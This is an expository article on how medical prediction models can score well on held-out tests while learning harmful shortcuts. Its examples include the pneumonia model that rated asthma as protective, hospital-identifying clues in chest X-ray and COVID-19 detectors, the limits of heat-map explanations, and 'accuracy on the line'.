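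All these patients were treated in hospital, including those who appeared to be at low risk. Cooper and colleagues stated that using their predictions to decide who could be treated at home would require assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this assumption with their records. The ideal test would randomly assign patients to hospital or home, but that would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. Cooper and colleagues called high accuracy "necessary, but insufficient" for a useful decision aid.

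*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned, from one of the project's datasets, the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, but the paper attributes it to treatment. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

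Caruana had worked on the original study, and his explanation is plausible. However, the 2015 paper gives no figures on intensive care, and the 46 features do not include it. Other causes may have contributed. People with asthma may seek help sooner when they have trouble breathing, or doctors may admit them with milder pneumonia. None of these explanations would make it safe to send patients home because they have asthma.

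The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. Their AUROC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these patients, and on another dataset it was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but the effect was stored as a single weight that the researchers could see and change.

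### One curve per feature

Logistic regression is easy to read because it treats each feature so simply: every extra year of age adds the same amount to the risk score. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the straight lines with curves:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46}).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve that the computer learns from the data. For example, the curve for age can stay flat until 50 and then climb. Because the model only adds the curves together, 46 graphs show the whole model. Caruana and colleagues also used an extended version, GA²M, which adds terms for pairs of features. They kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the total to 56 graphs.

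A doctor can work out a prediction from the graphs. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. The age curve is −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 for patients aged 86. If every other term is zero, the predicted risk is about 8% for a 40-year-old and 14% for an 86-year-old. The asthma graph has only two points, and the point for "yes" is lower than the point for "no".

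Caruana and colleagues used the same split into training and test patients as the 1997 study:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA²M | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but the two additive models did best, so the researchers lost no accuracy by choosing a model that doctors could read. A conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the readable model matched the best neural networks from the 1990s on this problem.

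The graphs also showed patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape, and they found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, and 91% of patients had a zero.

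A doctor can correct the asthma effect by deleting its graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it only makes asthma neutral, so the predicted risk may still be too low for a patient with asthma at home. Redrawing it takes medical judgement, because the records don't show how much asthma should raise the risk.

A neural network can contain the same pattern without anyone noticing. The 1997 network had 63 inputs and about 600 weights. The asthma input fed into eight intermediate units, each of which combined it with the other inputs and passed the sum through a curved function. The effect of asthma could therefore differ between patients and could not be read from any single weight. A researcher could switch asthma from "no" to "yes" in each record and see how the prediction changed, but would first have to think of checking asthma. Caruana and colleagues were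 certain that the networks had learned the asthma rule, but they inferred this from the other models and did not report such a test.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it without that feature. They rejected the networks because there might be similar patterns that nobody had found. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive care, and a network could then recommend sending them home.

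### Why a held-out test cannot reveal the danger

Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients with pneumonia, 1,000 of whom have asthma. The asthma patients all go to intensive care, and 5% of them die. The other 9,000 go to an ordinary ward, and 10% of them die. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthma patients would have died.

A simple model that uses only asthma predicts a 5% risk of death for patients who have it and 10% for everyone else. Both numbers are correct and will match the death rates among held-out patients from the same hospital. The hospital then starts treating at home anyone with a predicted risk below 6%, and 200 of the next 1,000 asthma patients die instead of 50.

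Let $Y_1$ be 1 if a patient would die with intensive care, and $Y_0$ be 1 if the patient would die without it. The model estimates the first of these quantities, but the hospital needs the second:

$$P(Y_1 = 1 \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.05, \qquad P(Y_0 = 1 \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.20.$$

Every asthma patient in the records received intensive care, so the records contain no information about the death rate without it. At another hospital, intensive care might make no difference, with 5% of asthma patients dying either way. That hospital's records could still be identical to the first's. Accuracy, AUROC, cross-validation results and bootstrap intervals would then be identical too, because they are calculated from the records. But sending 1,000 asthma patients home would cause 150 additional deaths at the first hospital and none at the second.

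The dangerous model would even score better on a held-out test than a corrected one. Only 5% of asthma patients die under present care, so if a doctor raised the model's prediction for them from 5% to 20%, its average squared error for them would rise from 0.0475 to 0.07. The 5% prediction is accurate for patients who receive present care, but it would mislead a doctor deciding whether to withhold that care.

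Testing the model at another hospital helps only if that hospital treats asthma differently. If it had intensive care beds for half of its asthma patients and assigned the beds by lottery, 12.5% of these patients would die, and the test would show that the prediction of 5% was wrong. In practice, doctors give the beds to the sickest patients, so those left on the ward are milder cases and may die less often than those in intensive care. A naive comparison could then suggest that intensive care is harmful. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment also affects the outcome.

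### Causal blind spots

The asthma problem comes from leaving treatment out of the model. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) describe the risk such a model predicts as a risk "under current care". Their more recent example is QRISK3, which British doctors use to help decide who should start statins. Some people in its training data began taking statins during follow-up. A patient may therefore get a low predicted risk because similar people took statins, and that low risk may lead the doctor not to prescribe them.

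Adding treatment as an input does not solve this. PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes the use of blood pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes these drugs, it predicts a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the drug entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. That doesn't mean she should stop taking them, because people who take the drugs often have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include.

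Training only on people who were not treated does not help either. Van Geloven and colleagues expect that such a model would again give this woman a risk of about 11%, because it would have learned from healthier people. It is also common to use only people who were treated. A review of 58 studies predicting outcomes on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, found that all of them used only patients who had received it. The stated main aim of eleven of these studies was to inform decisions about who should start ECMO.

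Van Geloven and colleagues call these problems "causal blind spots" and recommend models that estimate a separate risk for each treatment option. Observational records can support such estimates if they include every important reason for the doctors' choices. This is a demanding assumption, and some comparable patients must also have received each option. At the invented hospital, every asthma patient received intensive care, so no adjustment could estimate their risk without it.

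### When harm improves the score

At the invented hospital, monitoring the model after its introduction would reveal the harm, but only after patients had died. The model's AUROC would fall from 0.53 to 0.45 because the patients it ranked as safest would now be the most likely to die.

But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the score can also rise when patients are harmed. In their main example, a medical centre wants to reduce overtreatment with radiotherapy among people with terminal cancer, so it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they tend to die sooner. But their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the people it would have helped.

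A hypothetical example shows what happens to the AUROC. In a group of 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In another group of 1,000 with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| Change in care | Deaths before | Deaths after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma patients sent home | 950 | 1,100 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
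| No radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The radiotherapy model separates survivors from non-survivors better after doctors start using it, because its use makes the outcomes it predicts more common. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment hurts nobody and doctors now give it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC cannot fall, whether the change helps or harms patients. In simulations in their 2023 preprint, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

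They also consider calibration, which means that predicted risks match actual risks. For example, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk should have the outcome. In the same simple setting, they prove that a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if nobody's treatment changes or the changes have no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes too far, because doctors may want to stop treatments that have no effect. The Pittsburgh project aimed to find patients who would do equally well at home. A model that found them would stay calibrated while saving money and sparing people a hospital stay.

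Doctors sometimes never find out whether a prediction was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patient's death then matches the prediction, even if the patient could have recovered. If a model is tested on such cases, its predictions of death count as correct even when the patient died because of the doctors' prediction.

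### What a readable curve leaves out

Readable models exposed the asthma rule, but their curves show only what a model learned, which need not match what causes the disease. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with simulated patients, for whom every cause was known. In the simulation, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Older age and diabetes also cause kidney disease, and diabetes leads doctors to prescribe insulin. The researchers trained a model on 20,000 hospital patients, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin but not diabetes. On 100,000 new patients, it had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated.

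They then used SHAP, a standard explanation method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features. Insulin had the strongest link to kidney disease, although it does not cause the disease in the simulation. Smoking had the weakest, because blood pressure already carried its information. Older age seemed to lower the risk, the reverse of its true effect. This happened because the data included only hospital patients. Older people are in hospital for many reasons, so a young patient is more likely to be there because of kidney disease.

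The model described the hospital patients accurately, and its descriptions would help to predict kidney disease in similar patients. But a doctor who read them as causal might stop a patient's insulin. Carriero and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to models simple enough to read directly.

In the pneumonia study, doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. An effect of treatment is much harder to spot when it points in the expected direction. For example, the age curve jumps at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. The jump could also be an artefact of the model. A reader who expects risk to rise with age has little reason to question it.

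### Validation without explanation

These limits are part of the case for using unexplainable models. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that people find it hard not to read explanations causally. They may trust a model too much when its explanation fits their beliefs, or reject a good model when it does not. The paper argues that trust should instead depend on rigorous validation and on impact studies, which measure what happens when doctors and patients use the model. Doctors already accept some drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood, because trials have shown that they work.

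Validation alone is enough when the prediction will not change anyone's treatment. For example, a hospital might predict how many intensive care beds it will need, or a regulator might compare hospitals' death rates after allowing for how sick their patients were. The pneumonia database was collected mainly for such comparisons. For these uses, the low predicted risk for asthma patients is correct, and a doctor who raised it would make the predictions worse.

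For treatment decisions, the defence depends on the impact studies. The Pittsburgh models passed validation, and more validation on patients receiving the same care would not have exposed the asthma problem. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested a suitable trial, which would give the decision aid to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend randomizing caregivers. If patients do better when their doctors have the model, that is good evidence for using it in similar settings, even if nobody can explain its predictions.

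Such a trial can still miss harm to a small group. Suppose only 1% of the invented hospital's patients had asthma. Sending them home would raise the overall death rate from 9.95% to 10.10%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 630,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Counting deaths among asthma patients separately would reveal the harm with far fewer patients, but the researchers would have to know beforehand to watch that group, which they could have learned from the asthma graph in a readable model.

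## Chest X-rays and clues from the hospital

The Pittsburgh pneumonia models used 46 named features, so a doctor could at least check what a model did with asthma. A neural network that reads X-rays gets tens of thousands of pixel values instead, and the hospital is not a named input. But hospitals position patients differently, use different machines and mark their images differently. A network can learn these differences and use them to guess who is ill.

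### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks that classify X-rays stay accurate at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports also counted a case as positive if the radiologist raised pneumonia only as a possibility.

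The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each on patients held out from training, and used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
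| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's images did clearly worse at the other training hospital. The smaller drops in Indiana were within the margin of error, which was wide because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The score of the network trained on both hospitals' images fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana.

That 0.931 is odd, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. Stratified evaluation means scoring a model separately within groups that share the value of a suspected confounder (here, the hospital). It shows that training on both hospitals' X-rays hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick from healthy patients within either hospital.

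The extra score came from comparisons between hospitals. In the mixed test set, about 73% of the pairs that the AUROC compares consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right. It ties on the 25% of pairs where both images come from the same hospital, which count as half, and gets the last 2% wrong, for an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, which uses only the hospital each image came from, and got 0.861.

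A network can easily identify the hospital an X-ray came from. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. They then divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each to see which regions identified the hospital. The corners were especially informative, because technicians put a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the token would have left plenty of other clues, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

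None of this proves that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a clue, so the researchers ran an experiment. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
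|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on held-out patients from the same two hospitals. This is strong evidence that the networks used the difference in rates. The ranking was exactly reversed in Indiana, but that ranking is less certain because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

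Mixing hospitals isn't necessarily harmful. In the first table, the score of the network trained on both dropped the most in Indiana but was still the highest there. More varied training data may have helped the network even though the data contained a shortcut.

### Site and equipment as confounders

The hospital is a confounder in these data because it affects both how an image looks and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. The same problem can arise within one hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%) than among the emergency patients (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark inverted. The researchers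 noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A model built for a single hospital and tested only there could use the department as a shortcut without losing accuracy.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between hospitals and between time periods by source. The patients may differ, the staff may measure or select them differently, or the meaning of a diagnosis may change. For example, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

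When a model does worse on patients from a new hospital, the right fix depends on the cause. In an example that Butler and colleagues invented, a model for predicting sepsis fails at a new hospital. The investigators give more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's patients, but that doesn't help because the failure comes from different monitoring equipment. They need to recalibrate the measurements instead. A lower external score therefore isn't enough to identify the cause, which could be a shortcut, an equipment change, or a difference in the disease itself between the two groups of patients.

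### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many research groups announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that several groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

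They rebuilt such a dataset. The positives were 408 images from an online collection, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negatives were the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues used, all taken by 2015, before the disease existed. They also built a dataset that looked safer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the Valencia region of Spain.

A network trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. A network trained on the Spanish images had an AUROC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on images from the first dataset. The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more than half. In the Spanish data, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. These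 differences could create shortcuts, though DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer of them than in the first dataset because all the Spanish images came from one region.

The drop also occurred in simpler models, so it could not be explained just by complicated networks being unusually prone to shortcuts. Another possible explanation was that images chosen for a scientific paper might show the disease more clearly than images of people who had merely tested positive. To check this, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images and counted only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

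To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps like those in the horse study. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a separate pair of networks to redraw negative images so that they looked positive, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed text markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class. Because this method searches for every difference between the two groups of images, it can find clues that a heat map misses, but it can also find clues that a particular detector does not use.

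The most direct evidence came from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues exchanged only the text markers on a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's predicted chance of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the prediction more than the marker swap did. On the positive image, the marker swap lowered the prediction more than any of the 1,000 random swaps. They also moved a negative patient's shoulders into the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, and the predicted odds rose about 700-fold. For the journal version, they repeated both experiments on a random sample of images and confirmed the results.

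The researchers cropped off the outer part of every image, which removed most of the text, and retrained the networks. Accuracy at the other hospitals did not improve, probably because the networks used other clues instead, such as the size of the lungs in the frame. However, using positives and negatives from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period raised the external AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80, even with about a twentieth as many images.

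Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one suspected shortcut. Sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can find only shortcuts for which someone has built a detector, so a dataset that passes may still contain others.

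### Shortcuts that pass an external test

External validation exposed the shortcut in these COVID-19 detectors because the text markers meant something different in the other dataset. External validation works less well when both datasets contain the same shortcut, as they would have in the two-hospital example if both hospitals had sorted patients by ward.

In both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, COVID-19 was more common among men than women. Networks of the same type could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray very well, even on images from other hospitals. A COVID-19 detector could therefore use sex as a clue and gain accuracy on both datasets. Some differences in patient positioning were also the same in both datasets.

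DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. They measured that about half of the performance disappeared at other hospitals, and inferred that some of the rest could come from shortcuts that both datasets share. This second step is an inference because showing that a network can recognise sex does not show how much a COVID-19 detector relied on it. The conclusion is plausible, but the true share is unknown.

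Treatment can create shortcuts that exist at almost every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might do well at any hospital that uses such tubes, yet miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who need the diagnosis most and don't have a tube yet. Scoring the model separately on patients without tubes would reveal this problem, whereas adding another hospital to the external test wouldn't.

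### What a heat map measures

Researchers have many ways of making heat maps, which they also call attribution methods. DeGrave and colleagues used one called expected gradients. It compares the image $x$ with other images $x'$, in their case COVID-negative images from the training data. For pixel $i$ and a model with output $f$, the attribution is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

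where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that blends the two images. The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the pixel. The method multiplies this by the difference between the pixel and its counterpart in the comparison image, then averages over many comparisons and blends.

A very simple model shows what can go wrong. If the output is just a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight $w_i$ on pixel $i$, the formula becomes

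$$\phi_i(x) = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the pixel's average value in the comparison images. A pixel can score highly because the model gives it a large weight, or because it looks unusual in this image. A white letter in a normally black corner will stand out on the map even if its weight is modest.

In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, which made it a useful clue. In another, they put it on half of each, so it was useless as a clue. A third version had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

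| Training images | Test: watermark is a clue | Test: watermark is useless | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark is a clue | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark is useless | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROCs show that only the first group of networks had learned to use the watermark as a clue, since that group's score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. If heat maps reveal what a network has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more for that group.

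The attribution maps revealed little about whether a network had learned to use the watermark as a clue. Clark and colleagues applied five popular attribution methods and measured how much of the importance fell on the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network had learned to use it explained at most 3%. Even networks trained on images without watermarks produced maps that highlighted the watermark. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't depend on the network at all.

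Some of the importance assigned to the watermarks was real, because they did affect the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which discards whether a pixel pushed the answer towards "cat" or "dog". They used household pets and a conspicuous watermark, so the exact percentages may not apply to X-rays. Even so, an auditor who sees a text marker highlighted on a heat map can't tell whether the network uses it to make a diagnosis or whether it is highlighted simply because it has sharp edges.

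One of the five methods highlighted watermarks whether or not they were informative. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used that method, with the same settings, on the horse photographs. The case against the horse classifier therefore depends on the cut-and-paste experiment, just as the case against the COVID-19 detectors depends on the marker swaps.

Heat maps can also miss a shortcut. A patient's sex affects the whole chest, so it may not produce a bright spot anywhere. A highlighted lung might reflect disease or just the machine's contrast setting. DeGrave and colleagues recommend checking maps across a large sample of images. They found that several developers of COVID-19 detectors had published maps for only one to three images and reported no sign of a shortcut, although their training data mixed sources in the same risky way.

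Software can sort such a sample into groups, but Delzer and Bender found that a standard tool for this did poorly when the shortcut was visually complex or when very few images lacked it. They still see value in explanation methods. When they compared ways to repair a model that uses a shortcut, those based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one adds edited versions of the training images that break the link between the shortcut and the label.

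### Taking the evidence away

Another check is to delete the part of the input that should contain the answer. If a lung disease detector works just as well when the lungs are covered, it is relying on information from elsewhere. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports that Haynes and colleagues tried this with COVID-19 X-ray models, and some performed just as well with the lungs covered.

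The same approach works for sound. Researchers hope to detect dementia from the way people talk, and many use recordings from the Pitt corpus. Jouaiti and Ma cite a 2024 report by Liu and colleagues that a model could identify the speakers with Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of these recordings. This was probably because the recordings of patients and healthy people differed in some way unrelated to speech, such as the microphone or background noise.

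To check whether this was an isolated case, Jouaiti and Ma audited five other collections of clinical speech. For each one, they trained the same kind of classifier on the full recordings, on only the first second, and on only the parts without speech. The first second often contained silence, setup noise or the experimenter's voice. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives their results for unprocessed audio with one of their three sets of sound features. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means the model finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms.

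| Collection | Task | Speakers | F1, first second | F1, silence only | F1, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

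On TORGO, the classifier did slightly better with silence than with speech. In another feature set, the most important features were related to loudness, which depends on where the microphone stands. Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness of the recordings, but the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifier had to identify the recording site instead. It succeeded, which means that the recordings contain information about the site, much as the X-rays did.

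The other rows are less alarming. With the unprocessed MDVR-KCL audio, the classifier did much worse without speech, as it should if speech contains the useful evidence. For depression, the classifier learned little even from the full recordings, which could explain its three equal scores. About 76% of the speakers in that collection were not depressed, so a rule that calls nobody depressed would have an F1 score of about 0.66 by the same weighted measure. The samples are also tiny; a fifth of the TORGO speakers is three people.

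A good score on silence doesn't show that a model trained on full recordings uses the same clues, and Jouaiti and Ma do not say that those clues account for all of the performance. Silence may also contain some real evidence, since an illness can affect breathing and pauses.

An example from outside medicine shows how hard it is to clean up a dataset that has failed such a test. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label, and none of its text, had a perfect F1 score because the real and fake articles used different labels. The name of one news agency also appeared in 99.2% of the real articles. Verma removed the labels, the agency's name and thousands of duplicates, but the score of a classifier that read the text fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. The real articles all came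 from that agency, and the remaining text still had its house style. On a separate collection of political claims, the trained models had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing.

### Accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere

These cases may give too gloomy a picture. In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested many models on data from their original source and on data from elsewhere, and found a strong correlation between the two scores, which they called "accuracy on the line". If that pattern holds, a held-out test may overstate how accurate a model will be in a new place, but people can still use it to pick the best model.

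The line is straight once both accuracies go through the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy elsewhere}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy at home}) + b.$$

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$. A model with 90% accuracy at home then has about 78% elsewhere, and a model with 95% at home has about 87% elsewhere. Both models lose accuracy, but the second is still more accurate than the first.

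*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends the idea to unlabelled data. When accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree fall on the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so a hospital could estimate $a$ and $b$ from its own unlabelled X-rays and use them to predict each model's accuracy there.

This is good evidence for using held-out accuracy to choose between models when the line holds, but much weaker evidence that the chosen model reasons correctly. If all the models use the same shortcut to some degree, they can all lose accuracy in a new place and keep the same ranking. The line is also a tendency across models and datasets, and strong shortcuts can break it.

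*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that a spurious correlation bends the line into a moon shape. The agreement rates also form a moon, but it lies above the accuracy moon, so agreement no longer gives a reliable estimate of accuracy. One reason may be that models that use the same shortcut agree even when they are all wrong.

The relationship can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers coloured handwritten digits so that the colour helped to predict the label, and mislabelled some of the training data. The usual relationship broke down among models trained until they fitted even the wrong labels. It returned when the labels were clean or training stopped earlier. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports a reversal in real data. In-distribution (ID) data resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution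 (OOD) data comes from elsewhere.

Zech and colleagues' five samples also show a reversal, since the network with the highest score on its own held-out test had the lowest score on the Indiana data. But these networks differed in both training data and held-out test, whereas "accuracy on the line" normally refers to models that share both.

### When the best model is the worst

Even where the line holds on average, it may fail for a large group of patients. Olawale Salaudeen, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues at MIT found that the model with the best average accuracy in its original setting could be the worst model for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). Their datasets included chest X-rays, hate speech and images of cancer tissue.

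The model with the best overall accuracy can be the worst on 75% of cases. Suppose three quarters of a new hospital's patients are in one group and the rest are in another. Model A is right for 78% of the larger group and 96% of the smaller, so its overall accuracy is 82.5%. If model B is right for 80% of each group, A has the better average but is less accurate for most patients. A is only two percentage points less accurate than B in the larger group, so the worst model for a group does not necessarily perform badly on it.

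Salaudeen's algorithm, OODSelect, finds such groups from the models' mistakes. He trained thousands of models on data from one setting and recorded their accuracy. He then ran them on labelled data from another setting and searched for a subset of cases that the models with the highest original accuracy tended to get wrong. The researchers separated out the cases that models misclassified most often, to avoid mistaking difficult cases for evidence of a shortcut.

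This way of choosing does favour the finding, because the algorithm selects cases that break the pattern, and some would do so by chance. Suppose there are 2,000 models and 1,000 patients, and a model's original accuracy is unrelated to whether it is right about any of these patients. Original accuracy will still, by chance, have a slightly negative correlation with being right for about 500 of them. If a researcher groups those 500 together, and the models make their errors independently, the correlation between original accuracy and accuracy on the group will be about −0.4, which looks substantial but results only from the selection.

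As a simple safeguard, a researcher can choose the subset using some of the models and then measure the correlation using the others. The correlation would disappear if it came from luck but should remain if a shared shortcut caused it. This test would still not show how often a hospital will see such patients, because the subset was chosen for being unusual. The range of 6% to 75% describes how large a failing group can be when the person searching for it already knows the answers.

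Some of the X-ray results are harder to attribute to chance, because they concern groups that a doctor could define without looking at any model's errors. Models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the membrane around the lungs) and on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital can test a model on each group before adopting it, if it has enough labelled X-rays from its own patients.

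## Tumour mutations predicted from tissue images

Tumour mutations tend to occur in particular combinations, so a model can predict one mutation from a tissue image by recognising the effects of another. It may do well at every hospital where the combination is common, whereas a model that relies on recognising a hospital's X-ray machine loses that clue at another hospital.

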